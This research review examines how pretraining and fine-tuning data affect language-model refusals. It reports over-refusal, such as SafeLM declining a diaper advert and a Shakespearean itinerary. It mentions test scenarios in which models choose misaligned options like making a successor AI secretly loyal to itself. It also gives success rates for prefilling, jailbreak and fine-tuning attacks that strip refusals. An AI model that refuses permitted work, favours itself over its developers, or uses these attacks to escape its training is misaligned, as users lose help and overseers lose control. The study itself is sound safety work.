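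In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, the same group (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested when to introduce the altered text. They trained models on 600 billion tokens and introduced it at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model trained only on safe text. With ordinary decoding, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the 20% start did best. The model that started at 0% had trained on the most altered text, so the amount of that text alone can't explain the ranking. With SafeBeam, the earliest start worked best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the warning token goes with.

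This design can't show whether safety text needs to come last, because in all three versions that used safety text, the altered text continued until pretraining ended.

### Does SafeLM refuse too much?

Maini and colleagues tested SafeLM on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful and concluded that safety pretraining had not made it less helpful, although they acknowledge "modest impacts" from over-refusal in their introduction. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) were much more critical in *Beyond Safe Data*. They found that SafeLM refused to write a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan because the style was not "culturally appropriate", and an advertisement for diapers because it involved a children's product.

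On 300 ordinary requests, SafeLM scored 88.7% for helpfulness, compared with 93.7% for a standard model that Li and colleagues trained themselves. On a test of following exact instructions, such as length limits, SafeLM scored 13% and the standard model scored 27%. Li and colleagues blame severe over-refusal for this.

The false refusals are real, but their cause is uncertain. SafeLM and the standard model differed in both pretraining and SFT data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. Sam and colleagues held SFT fixed. Under ordinary decoding, their models complied slightly more often with harmless requests when the safety text came early in pretraining, but with SafeBeam, adding the text early slightly increased false refusals. Given these results, the pretraining text is unlikely to have caused the false refusals on its own.

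### Teaching a model to check its own text

As an alternative, Li and colleagues divided pretraining documents into segments of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to label each one "Safe" or "Unsafe", with a category such as violence for unsafe segments. They inserted the label after each segment, followed by the token that ends a document if the label was "Unsafe". A model trained on this text learns to label what it has just written and to stop if the label is "Unsafe".

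They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and gave the base models the same kind of completion test that Maini and colleagues had used. The ordinary model had an unsafe rate of 9.89%. Inserting these "safety reflections" reduced it to 2.92%, and also adding short hints that connected each segment to the next reduced it to 1.01%. These figures can't be compared with SafeLM's 11%, because the two groups trained on different data and even the ordinary model here had a rate far below the 44% of Maini and colleagues' standard model.

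The fall is also weak evidence about refusal. A model that begins a harmful answer, labels it unsafe and breaks off is somewhat less harmful, but it hasn't learned from this text to refuse requests.

Li and colleagues trained models with reflections in the pretraining data, in the SFT data, in both, and in neither. They then ran a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first few characters of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. The table gives the share of attacks that produced harmful help.

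| Attack success rate | No reflections in SFT | Reflections in SFT |
|---|---|---|
| No reflections in pretraining | 64.2% | 17.7% |
| Reflections in pretraining | 65.5% | 7.5% |

Reflections in pretraining did not help by themselves here, probably because SFT on answers without reflections teaches the model to stop writing them. On AdvBench, an attack with machine-optimised strings succeeded 60% of the time against the model with reflections only in pretraining, compared with 36% against the ordinary model. But when SFT also included reflections, having them in pretraining lowered the success rate of prefilling attacks by another 10 percentage points.

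Fine-tuning can also remove the habit easily. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the full model on GSM8K and kept its unsafe rate at zero by mixing in about 30 of the original SFT examples and changing the prompt so that each answer began with a reflection. Without those two measures, the rate was 20.75%. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, it was 79.5%. Anyone who downloads the model's weights can fine-tune it without either measure.

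### The last 500 million tokens

SafeLM's advantage was barely detectable after SFT but large after more training. Lu and colleagues studied this pattern in their six-branch experiment from July 2026, which gives the best evidence on whether the pretraining text affects how long refusals last.

All six branches started from a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B that had trained on about 49 billion tokens. Each then read 500 million tokens from one of these sources:

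- educational web text;
- web text chosen by a different quality filter;
- writing about how AI should behave, including OpenAI's published specification for its models and surveys of people's values;
- safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts;
- mathematical web text;
- synthetic educational text.

The shared SFT data had 100,000 examples, including some safety and refusal data. For DPO, Lu and colleagues used 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences come from AI feedback. These pairs reward helpfulness and do not target safety. They ran the SFT and DPO stages three times with different random seeds.

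They compare the branches by refusal erosion, written $E_b(c)$ for branch $c$ on test set $b$. A branch's protection, $P_b(c)$, is how much less refusal it lost than the web branch:

$$E_b(c) = R_b(\theta_c^{\text{SFT}}) - R_b(\theta_c^{\text{post}}), \qquad P_b(c) = E_b(\text{web}) - E_b(c)$$

Here $\theta_c^{\text{SFT}}$ is the branch's model after SFT and $\theta_c^{\text{post}}$ is the same model after DPO or RL. The measure distinguishes a branch whose refusals persist through DPO or RL from one that only had more refusals after SFT.

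After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%. DPO then lowered the web branch's refusal rate by 32.2 points, to about 57%, and the safety branch's by 24.0 points, to about 64%.

| Test set | Erosion, web branch | Erosion, safety branch | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe half | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
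| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

About a fifth of the prompts in BeaverTails, another set of harmful requests, also appeared in the sources of the safety text, so the researchers removed them before calculating these figures. Memorised prompts can't explain the effect, because it is largest on XSTest, which barely overlaps with the safety text.

Any extra training helps a little, since a copy of the model that skipped the 500 million tokens lost 37.8 points under the same DPO. The second web source and the mathematical text gave no more protection than ordinary web text. The synthetic educational text gave a good deal of extra protection on XSTest but little on AdvBench, and nobody has explained why.

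The writing about how AI should behave had almost no overall effect, even though it contained more stock refusal phrases than the safety text, so copying phrases is a poor explanation for the safety branch's advantage. Lu and colleagues suggest that working through harmful scenarios and criticising bad answers prepares the model in a way that later training doesn't easily undo. But they found no mechanism. DPO changed the weights of both branches by the same amount, and measurements along the refusal direction didn't clearly separate them.

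#### Order and dose

The additional pair of branches trained on the safety text and the second web source in opposite orders. When the safety text came last, DPO removed 2.6 points on AdvBench, 25.2 on BeaverTails and 34.8 on XSTest. When it came first, DPO removed 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points, respectively. Training on another 500 million tokens of web text after the safety text was therefore enough to undo most of the benefit.

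That makes it less likely that a few safety documents early in pretraining will have a lasting effect. The amount of data is also a problem, because the same 500 million tokens gave less protection when Lu and colleagues added them to later checkpoints.

| Tokens before the added text | Added text as a share of these | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
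| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

The middle figure varied so much between seeds that the true effect could easily be zero. The first figure is slightly above the 8.2 points given earlier because these averages include the overlapping prompts. Reducing the amount of text added at the 49-billion-token checkpoint had a similar effect, with a clear signal at 50 million added tokens and almost none at 5 million.

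The late checkpoint's web branch also refused more harmful requests after DPO, about 85% on average compared with 57% at the early checkpoint. A model with much more pretraining may keep more of its refusals whatever text comes last, so ending with safety text would help less. The experiment therefore supports the idea that late pretraining text can affect refusals, but it gives little reason to expect 500 million tokens of safety text to help a commercial model as much.

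#### Other models and other training

The result also held in Pythia 1B, a model from another family, where DPO lowered the refusal rate by 25.3 points in the web branch and 10.5 in the safety branch. The branches were less closely matched after SFT than in OLMo, at 84.3% and 79.6%, but the safety branch started lower and still finished higher. When DPO used human votes from Chatbot Arena instead of UltraFeedback, the drops were 9.1 and 6.8 points, a smaller gap in the same direction.

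Lu and colleagues also replaced DPO with RL, training the model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and rewarding correct answers. Both branches reached about 59% accuracy, but refusals fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 points in the safety branch. With a second arithmetic task, they fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points. Neither task involved safety, so the drop in refusals was a side effect of the training, and its size depended partly on the final pretraining text.

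In OLMo, the safety branch also refused more harmless requests on a test of borderline prompts, and its score on four general ability tests was 0.9 points lower. The safety text preserved refusals, but there is little evidence that it made the model's answers less harmful, since a separate classifier measured at most a weak difference in harmfulness between the two branches' outputs.

### Text about how AI systems behave

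Base models learn what an AI assistant is like from what people write about AI, including a lot of fiction in which the AI turns on its makers. To test whether this matters, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on the ordinary mix and another on a mix with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary mix plus about 1% of synthetic stories, articles and papers, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

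The test had 4,174 scenarios with two options each, such as whether an AI designing its successor should make it loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to itself. On the scenarios for which the researchers had written matching documents, the ordinary base model chose the bad option 45% of the time. Removing discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, and adding examples of good behaviour lowered it to 9%. Adding good examples also lowered the rate on scenarios without matching documents, from 40% to 6%. Adding examples of bad behaviour raised the rate to 51% on the scenarios with matching documents and had no effect on the others.

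All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model now chose the bad option 34% of the time, and the model with good examples chose it 9% of the time. Oddly, the model that had read extra stories of bad behaviour did better than the ordinary one. A model with a clearer idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train away from it, which would also fit the poor results of training SafeLM on safe text alone.

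Late text worked well here too. Adding 500 million tokens of good examples at the end of pretraining gave a rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when about ten times as many tokens were spread throughout. Those 500 million tokens were only about 0.1% of the training data, a proportion at which Lu and colleagues' effect was already weak. But the documents described situations very like the test questions, and a model's choice between two written options is easier to influence than its refusal of a request.

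The experiment didn't measure refusals, so its results may not apply to them. Lu and colleagues' writing about how AI should behave barely protected refusals. A model can learn that a good AI lets its developers shut it down but not learn to refuse a user's request for a phishing email. Tice and colleagues point out that their added documents concern deception and power-seeking by AI, while the safety data in their SFT mix concerns misuse by people.

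### Removing knowledge

Some developers instead filter pretraining data to keep the model from learning dangerous facts. A model that doesn't know how to culture a pathogen can't explain how, whether or not it refuses. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the best-known test of this approach. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that the filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model from *Deep Ignorance* was ten times better than the best post-training safeguards at withstanding deliberate attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning.

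Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They identified individual tokens with medical content and removed them from the training of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model did about as well on medical text as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. It scored close to chance on two medical exams, and its answers to common health questions were correct about a tenth as often as an ordinary model's. Its performance on other subjects hardly changed.

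A filtered model can do well on a test that counts only harmful help, even if it never refuses, because it lacks the knowledge to give that help. If a model has only been trained to refuse, someone who gets past the refusal can use the knowledge it still has, but they would have to teach a filtered model what it is missing.

Knowing that harmful text was filtered from a model's pretraining data isn't enough to predict the effect on its refusals. In earlier studies of toxic language, models trained on less toxic text were harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests, possibly because a model has to recognise a dangerous question before it can decline it. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medical knowledge, where their filtered models generalised better from refusal training than unfiltered ones did. Nobody has tested why the results differ, but perhaps medical questions are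 easy to distinguish for a model trained on almost no medical text, while a model trained on little abuse finds it harder to tell abuse from ordinary rudeness.

A model can also infer filtered information from the data that remains. Li and colleagues invented a set of drugs and effects. In their setup, it was acceptable to ask what a drug does but not which drug causes a dangerous effect such as heart failure. They removed every sentence that gave a dangerous effect first and then the drug that causes it, and trained small models on the rest. After SFT, the models refused direct requests for such drugs. But a prefilling attack got the correct answer 31% of the time, and 43% of requests succeeded after harmless fine-tuning, because the models had learned what each drug does and could reverse those facts. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy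 on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%.

### The refusal examples that every model shared

In nearly all of these experiments, the SFT data included refusal examples. This is true of SafeLM, the safety reflections, Lu and colleagues' branches and Tice and colleagues' models. Holding that data fixed makes the comparison fair, but it also means that SFT could supply the refusals in every version. Lu and colleagues say that SFT installed the refusals they measured, so their experiment shows that pretraining text can help refusals survive, not that it produces them.

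The models are also small, from 1 to 7 billion parameters in the main experiments, and the effect of size is uncertain. Li and colleagues found that reflections in pretraining still helped at 4 billion parameters. But the gap narrowed with size, because larger models trained on reflections only during SFT were better at classifying unsafe text than smaller ones. Larger models may benefit less from reflections in pretraining because they learn more from the same SFT data.

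Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, came closest to removing the shared refusal examples. They trained existing base models on about 200 million tokens that mixed safety and general tasks, then ran SFT and RL without safety data. The added stage cut the average unsafe rate from 30.4% to 8.4% in Qwen3 1.7B and from 25.4% to 4.9% in Qwen3 8B. Most of the improvement remained after SFT and RL.

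However, the added text included harmful requests in the chat format, each followed by reasoning and then a refusal or a safe alternative, so Zhao and colleagues were still using refusal examples, but at an earlier stage. The stage also nearly doubled the smaller model's score on general tasks, from 29.8 to 58.6, which suggests that it had some of the same effects as instruction tuning. None of these experiments left refusal examples out of both stages, which would be necessary to show that pretraining text can produce lasting refusals without them.

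## Instruction tuning with the refusal examples left out

Leaving the refusal examples out of fine-tuning takes far less compute than altering the pretraining text, because it starts from a finished base model. If the tuned model still refuses harmful requests, it must have learned to do so from pretraining or from ordinary instruction data. The Tülu 3 project ran a well-documented test of this kind.

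### The Tülu 3 leave-out test

Three datasets in the Tülu 3 SFT mix deal with requests that a model should not simply carry out. CoCoNot supplies 10,983 prompts. Some are unsafe, and others are incomplete, have no definite answer, ask for something a language model can't do, or treat the model as if it were human. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix supply 50,000 prompts each. They include direct requests and adversarial ones, which hide their purpose behind role-play or similar tricks. Together the three datasets make up about 12% of the mix.

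The share of refusal examples is smaller than that, because the sets also contain contrastive examples. Lambert and colleagues found that these examples, such as those in CoCoNot, helped stop the model from refusing safe prompts. They also replaced WildGuardMix's responses with new ones from GPT-4o because a weaker model had written the originals, so Tülu 3 learned some of its refusals from GPT-4o's responses.

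The researchers then retrained their model several times from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out a different group of data each time.

| SFT data | Safety average | Knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Exact instructions (IFEval) | Chat quality (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 93.1 | 62.1 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 12.4 |
| Without the safety sets | 74.7 | 62.0 | 76.9 | 71.0 | 12.4 |
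| Without WildChat | 95.2 | 61.0 | 75.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 |
| Without "persona" data | 93.9 | 62.4 | 76.8 | 53.6 | 13.5 |
| Without maths data | 93.5 | 62.2 | 64.1 | 70.6 | 12.0 |

WildChat is a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4. The persona data consists of synthetic problems and instructions, each written to suit an invented character.

Removing the safety sets lowered the safety average by 18.4 points and each of the other eleven scores by at most 1.9 points. Lambert and colleagues describe the safety data as "generally orthogonal" to the rest. Removing the maths data lowered the GSM8K score by 12 points but left the safety average almost unchanged.

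### What a safety average of 74.7 means

The safety average is the unweighted mean of six tests. A classifier called WildGuard decides whether each response is a refusal. Four of the tests give credit only for refusing. The other two, XSTest and WildJailbreakTest, also give credit for answering harmless requests, which make up 250 of the 450 prompts in XSTest and 210 of the 2,210 in WildJailbreakTest.

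A model that answered every request would therefore average between 10.8 and 17.6. It would get 55.6 on XSTest and zero on four other tests. On WildJailbreakTest it would get 9.5 if every prompt counts equally, or 50 if the harmless and harmful parts count equally. Correct refusals raise the average much more than false refusals lower it, so a model that refused everything would average between 82.4 and 89.2, well above 74.7.

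These figures also put a lower limit on how often the leave-out model refused. Let $S$ be the safety average, $h$ the number of points available for answering harmless requests, and $r$ the share of harmful requests that the model refused, with each test weighted as in the average. The model can't have earned more than $h$ points from the harmless requests, so

$$r \;\geq\; \frac{S-h}{100-h}$$

With $S = 74.7$ and $h = 17.6$, the lower limit is 69%, and the smaller value of $h$ raises it to 72%. So a model whose SFT data contained no safety datasets still refused at least two-thirds of the harmful requests, many of which were adversarial.

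The leave-out model's average is about as good as those of some released chat models. On the same six tests, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 75.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct averaged 75.0. Meta's model scored 82.8 on HarmBench, which mostly contains direct requests, but only 45.0 on Do-Anything-Now, which wraps HarmBench requests in jailbreak prompts shared online. If the leave-out model's scores followed a similar pattern, the safety sets improved Tülu 3's resistance to jailbreaks more than its refusal of plain requests.

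The full mix's score of 93.1 may also be slightly inflated. WildGuardTest and WildJailbreakTest come from the same projects as two of the training sets, so the model had trained on very similar prompts. Lambert and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with the tests, but a new request in a familiar style is still easier for the model than one in an unfamiliar style.

### Refusals hidden in chat logs

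The leave-out run excluded the datasets labelled as safety data, but the remaining data may still have contained refusals. ChatGPT users sometimes ask for harmful things, and ChatGPT often declines. A model later trained on those conversations also learns from the refusals. A dataset described as "general chat" can therefore contain refusal examples that nobody chose to include.

Vicuna is a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun et al., 2023) points out that models trained on ShareGPT inherit some of ChatGPT's guardrails, and that Vicuna refuses to explain how to kill someone. Vicuna's refusals therefore can't show whether a model learns to refuse from harmless instructions alone.

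Lambert and colleagues excluded ShareGPT because its users had never agreed to have their conversations used for training, and used 100,000 GPT-4 conversations from WildChat instead. WildChat contains refusals too, and some later research depends on them. *RAW* (2026), for example, uses WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, to measure how a refusal affects whether the user continues the conversation.

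When the Tülu 3 team searched its training data for test questions, it also found users' attempts to get past a model's refusals. Before cleaning, prompts in the GPT-4 part of WildChat overlapped with 54% of Do-Anything-Now and 9% of JailbreakTrigger, both jailbreak tests. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, the figures were 90% and 75%. The overlap isn't surprising, since Do-Anything-Now is built from jailbreaks that circulated online, but it means the logs contain many attempts to get harmful answers, along with whatever the model replied.

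The team removed 5.4% of the WildChat set because of such overlaps. It also removed responses that mentioned a model or its developer, which would catch a refusal that begins by naming OpenAI but miss a plain "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." If only 1% of the 100,000 conversations contained a refusal like that, the leave-out model would have trained on 1,000 refusals. Bianchi and colleagues found that a few hundred safety examples can make a large difference.

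Researchers who want a clean baseline try to keep refusals out of the instruction data. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, a 2024 paper that proposes a new form of refusal training, used 60,000 "uncensored" samples from the instruction dataset Evol-Instruct as its general data. "Uncensored" usually means that someone has removed the refusals. The experiments also started from base models, so that no earlier instruction tuning could affect the result.

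#### The run without WildChat

Tülu 3's safety average rose from 93.1 to 95.2 when WildChat was left out. This seems to count against the idea that refusals hidden in WildChat are an important source of the model's own refusals, since one might then expect the average to fall. However, the model tested was still trained on all three safety sets.

| Safety average | With WildChat | Without WildChat |
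|---|---|---|
| With the safety sets | 93.1 | 95.2 |
| Without the safety sets | 74.7 | no result |

Another thousand refusals can add little to a model trained on 110,983 safety examples. The bottom right cell would show whether WildChat matters without those examples. A score near 74.7 there would mean that the remaining refusals came from pretraining or the rest of the mix, while a much lower score would suggest that they came from GPT-4's refusals in WildChat.

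Something about WildChat itself probably made the model more compliant. Removing 100,000 WildChat conversations raised the safety average by 2.1 points, while separate runs without roughly 285,000 persona examples and 334,000 maths examples gained only 0.8 and 0.4 points. Removing any large block of helpful answers makes the safety sets a bigger share of the mix, but if that were the whole explanation, the persona and maths runs should have gained more. GPT-4 may have gone along with many of the borderline requests and jailbreaks in the WildChat logs, in which case the model would have learned both refusal and compliance from them. The model may also have refused more of everything without WildChat, which would mostly raise this average.

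A two-point difference may also be partly due to chance. The 8B model's average over all twelve skills varied by only 0.3 points across five random seeds, but the score on a single skill can vary more than the average does.

### Instruction data from other projects

Lambert and colleagues ran the same tests on two models that other groups had trained from 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base models. Both scored far below the Tülu model trained without the refusal examples.

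The second version of an SFT model from RLHFlow, an open project on preference training, had the lower score, 43.5. *RLHF Workflow*, the project's 2024 paper, describes the sources of its SFT data as high-quality instruction datasets and names ShareGPT, SlimOrca, MathInstruct and Evol-Instruct, none of which is a safety dataset. RLHFlow trained the second version on a revised version of the data, which may have had different contents.

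The other model, MAmmoTH2 8B, scored 47.8. *MAmmoTH2* (2024) describes how the model's developers collected ten million pairs of instructions and responses from the web to improve reasoning, including scientific reasoning. It mentions no safety data. Text from web pages should also contain far fewer chatbot refusals than chat logs do.

| SFT data | Known safety data | Safety average | Harmful requests refused, at least |
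|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, full mix | 110,983 examples | 93.1 | 92% |
| Tülu 3 without the safety sets | Possible refusals in WildChat | 74.7 | 69% |
| MAmmoTH2 | None mentioned | 47.8 | 37% |
| RLHFlow, second version | None named; earlier version included ShareGPT | 43.5 | 31% |

The last column applies the lower limit derived above. If the classifier is right, even the weakest model refused at least three in ten harmful requests. MAmmoTH2 scored only 34.9 on the test of following exact instructions, compared with 71.0 for the Tülu model without safety sets, so some of its apparent refusals may be failures to follow instructions.

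The Tülu leave-out run differs from the other two by about 30 points, more than the 18.4 points that the safety sets added. The contents of the "general" data evidently matter a great deal. GPT-4's refusals in WildChat are an obvious possible cause, but the models also differ in almost everything else, including the version of Llama 3 they started from.

RLHFlow's score fits poorly with the simplest version of the hidden-refusal explanation. If its second dataset still included ShareGPT, the model's training data contained ChatGPT's refusals, but the model learned little from them. However, the number of refusals could vary between copies of ShareGPT, because Vicuna's developers never released theirs and later projects mostly used a community reconstruction. The refusals could also have been too few to matter among so many helpful answers.

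Released chat models don't help settle this. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, for example, clearly answers as an assistant, yet *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that it complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in a benchmark. But the paper stresses that the developers of such models haven't disclosed their alignment data, so outsiders can't tell which part of it is responsible for this behavior.

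### LIMA and its 13 safety examples

An influential early experiment suggested that instruction tuning needs very little data. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Human judges rated the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

The researchers took this as support for their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which says that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later tuning teaches it which style or format to use when responding to users. Applied to refusals, the hypothesis suggests that a base model already knows how to decline and needs only a few examples to learn when.

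LIMA's training set included 13 prompts with some degree of toxicity or malice. For each one, the researchers wrote a response that partly or fully rejected the request and explained why. They then tested the model on 30 potentially sensitive prompts and judged 80% of its responses safe. The model responded safely to six of the ten prompts with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, for example, but was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the user's bad intent was only implied.

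This is weak evidence by current standards. With six safe responses out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. A safe response also isn't necessarily a refusal. Above all, Zhou and colleagues didn't train a version without the 13 examples or give the 30 prompts to the base model, so they couldn't tell whether the examples had any effect.

LIMA's general data would have been unusually good for testing instruction tuning without refusal examples. Three-quarters of it came from community websites rather than from a chatbot. The researchers also dropped Stack Exchange answers written in the first person, which would have excluded most replies like "I can't help with that". Removing the 13 safety examples would have left hardly any refusals.

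### Does harmless tuning raise or lower refusal?

According to one of two opposing accounts, general instruction data makes the model answer reliably as a polite assistant, which brings out refusals the base model already had. Pythia's refusals jumped when the prompt introduced a helpful assistant, which suggests how strong this effect might be.

Bianchi and colleagues defend the other account, that such tuning trains compliance. In general instruction data, nearly every request gets a helpful answer. A model that learns this pattern will extend it to harmful requests, so "the better aligned a model is to follow instructions," the easier it is to get harmful content from it. They add that existing instruction datasets contain too little safety data to counteract this. Their LLaMA models tuned only on Alpaca, a general instruction set, answered some plainly criminal requests.

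The accounts are compatible, because they describe changes to different parts of the refusal rate. Suppose a model answers as an assistant with probability $a$, refuses harmful requests with probability $p$ when it does so, and refuses with probability $q$ otherwise. Its refusal rate is then

$$R = a\,p + (1-a)\,q$$

In an invented example, a base model with $a = 0.3$, $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.1$ refuses 31% of harmful requests. Instruction tuning raises $a$ to 1. If $p$ stays at 0.8, the refusal rate rises to 80%. If the examples of helping lower $p$ to 0.25, the rate falls to 25%, even though the model now always answers as an assistant.

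The Tülu leave-out run fits the first account better. Its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused fewer than half of the harmful requests in two tests, while the tuned model refused at least 69% of a harder set. The tuned model also followed exact instructions much better than RLHFlow's model and MAmmoTH2, yet it refused more than they did. Skill at following instructions doesn't by itself seem to make a model comply with harmful requests. But GPT-4's hidden refusals could explain both observations, and the base model's refusal rates come from different prompts and a different way of counting refusals.

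Evidence for the second account comes mainly from models that had already learned to refuse. When Maini and colleagues fine-tuned such models on harmless school mathematics, the models helped with harmful requests more often. So harmless data can make a model more compliant, but this result doesn't establish what happens to a base model, which refuses less to begin with and has not yet learned to answer consistently as an assistant.

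A direct test would tune a base model on harmless instructions, with every refusal removed from the data, and compare its responses to the same harmful requests before and after tuning. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, report something close to the before-and-after part of this test for Apertus 8B, an open multilingual model. They used two sets of harmful prompts in many languages, derived from HarmBench and WildGuardMix, and harmless prompts built from the same templates.

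| Apertus 8B | Base model | Instruction-tuned release |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate, HarmBench prompts | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| False refusals, HarmBench templates | 1.6% | 10.3% |
| Unsafe rate, WildGuardMix prompts | 3.1% | 10.5% |
| False refusals, WildGuardMix templates | 44.3% | 12.5% |

The tuned model was safer than the base model on the HarmBench prompts, which are single direct requests, but it also refused more harmless requests. On the WildGuardMix prompts, which are often long and adversarial, it was less safe and refused far fewer harmless requests. The base model's very low unsafe rate on WildGuardMix may come more from misreading the prompts than from recognizing harmful requests, since it also appeared to refuse almost half of the harmless versions. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of harmless data, because the tuned release reflects its developers' whole post-training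 process.

Even a clean experiment could give different results depending on whether researchers measured harmful answers or compliance. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) followed Llama models through several passes over the Alpaca data, using one classifier to judge whether responses were harmful and another to judge whether the model had complied. The models complied more often than they gave harmful answers, so some of their safe responses were not refusals. Between the first and fifth pass, the smallest model, with one billion parameters, gave harmful answers less often but complied more often.

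## How many refusal examples are needed

A LLaMA model fine-tuned only on Alpaca's general instructions gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that Bianchi and colleagues checked by hand. Their main experiment, in 2023, found that a few hundred safety examples were enough to change that. Later experiments with harder requests used tens of thousands.

### A few hundred examples

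Bianchi and colleagues started with 2,000 questions that hired workers had written to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. GPT-3.5 turned each question into an instruction and wrote a safe response, usually a refusal. For example, "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. The researchers mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these pairs with 20,000 Alpaca examples and trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on the data for four passes. Results were similar across the three models.

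With $s$ safety examples and $g$ general ones, the safety share is $s/(g+s)$. If there are 20,000 general examples, 500 safety examples make up 2.4% of the mix and 2,000 make up 9.1%.

Responses became less harmful on average with only 100 safety examples, and the researchers judged 500 to 1,000 enough for a substantial improvement. With 500, the mean harmfulness score on malicious instructions was 1.22 on a scale from 0 to 4. This score is hard to interpret because the scoring model also rated good answers to ordinary instructions as harmful.

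Adding the safety examples barely reduced general ability. On BoolQ, a reading test, the model trained without them scored 77.2% and the model trained with 2,000 scored 77.1%. Bianchi and colleagues note that Meta found much the same for Llama 2, where adding safety data did little harm to helpfulness as long as there was enough helpfulness data.

The main drawback was false refusals, which became more common as the researchers added safety data. With 2,000 examples, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?". The researchers say one likely reason is that the training set had too few harmless requests that look harmful.

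Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, used the same training recipe and counted harmful responses to 518 prompts, which makes the effect of each number of refusal examples easier to see.

| Safety examples added to 20,000 | Share | Harmful responses, LLaMA 7B | Harmful responses, LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 80 | 75 |
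| 300 | 1.5% | 50 | 16 |
| 500 | 2.4% | 27 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 14 | 5 |

The larger model needed 300 examples to do about as well as the smaller one did with 1,000. Bianchi and colleagues had left open whether the number needed depends on model size. This result suggests that it does, although it comes from only one pair of models.

Most of the harmful responses came from one of the four test sets, a collection of 178 requests for hateful statements about particular groups. With 100 safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave 70 harmful responses to these requests and only 10 to the other 340 prompts. Hate speech may need more examples, but the way responses were judged could also explain part of the gap. The judge appears to have been OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks for categories such as hate and violence and could easily miss a calmly written guide to burglary.

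The experiment has since become a rule of thumb. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) credits Bianchi and colleagues with finding that about 5% refusal pairs is often enough for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Bianchi and colleagues' own summary puts the share at 3% and gives no specific success rate. The 95% figure is roughly right for the re-run, where LLaMA 7B gave harmful responses to 2.7% of the prompts at a share of 4.8%, but all of those prompts were plain requests.

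### Plain requests are the easy case

Bianchi and colleagues deliberately left out adversarial attacks and expected experts to find ways past their models. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how much a small set of refusals helps against such attacks. They fine-tuned two chat models on 1,000 ordinary dialogues, with and without refusals of 100 HarmBench requests, and then tested them on 100 other HarmBench requests under several attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that produced harmful help.

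| Attack | Mistral 7B, no refusals | Mistral 7B, 100 refusals | Llama 3.1 8B, no refusals | Llama 3.1 8B, 100 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 67% | 34% | 25% | 17% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 74% | 27% | 68% | 54% |
| Machine-optimised strings | 87% | 84% | 73% | 68% |
| Prefilled start of an answer | 92% | 85% | 87% | 88% |

The refusals helped Mistral a good deal with plain requests and handwritten jailbreaks, but hardly protected either model from the last two attacks. Mistral still gave harmful help with 25 of the 100 plain requests it had just been trained to refuse.

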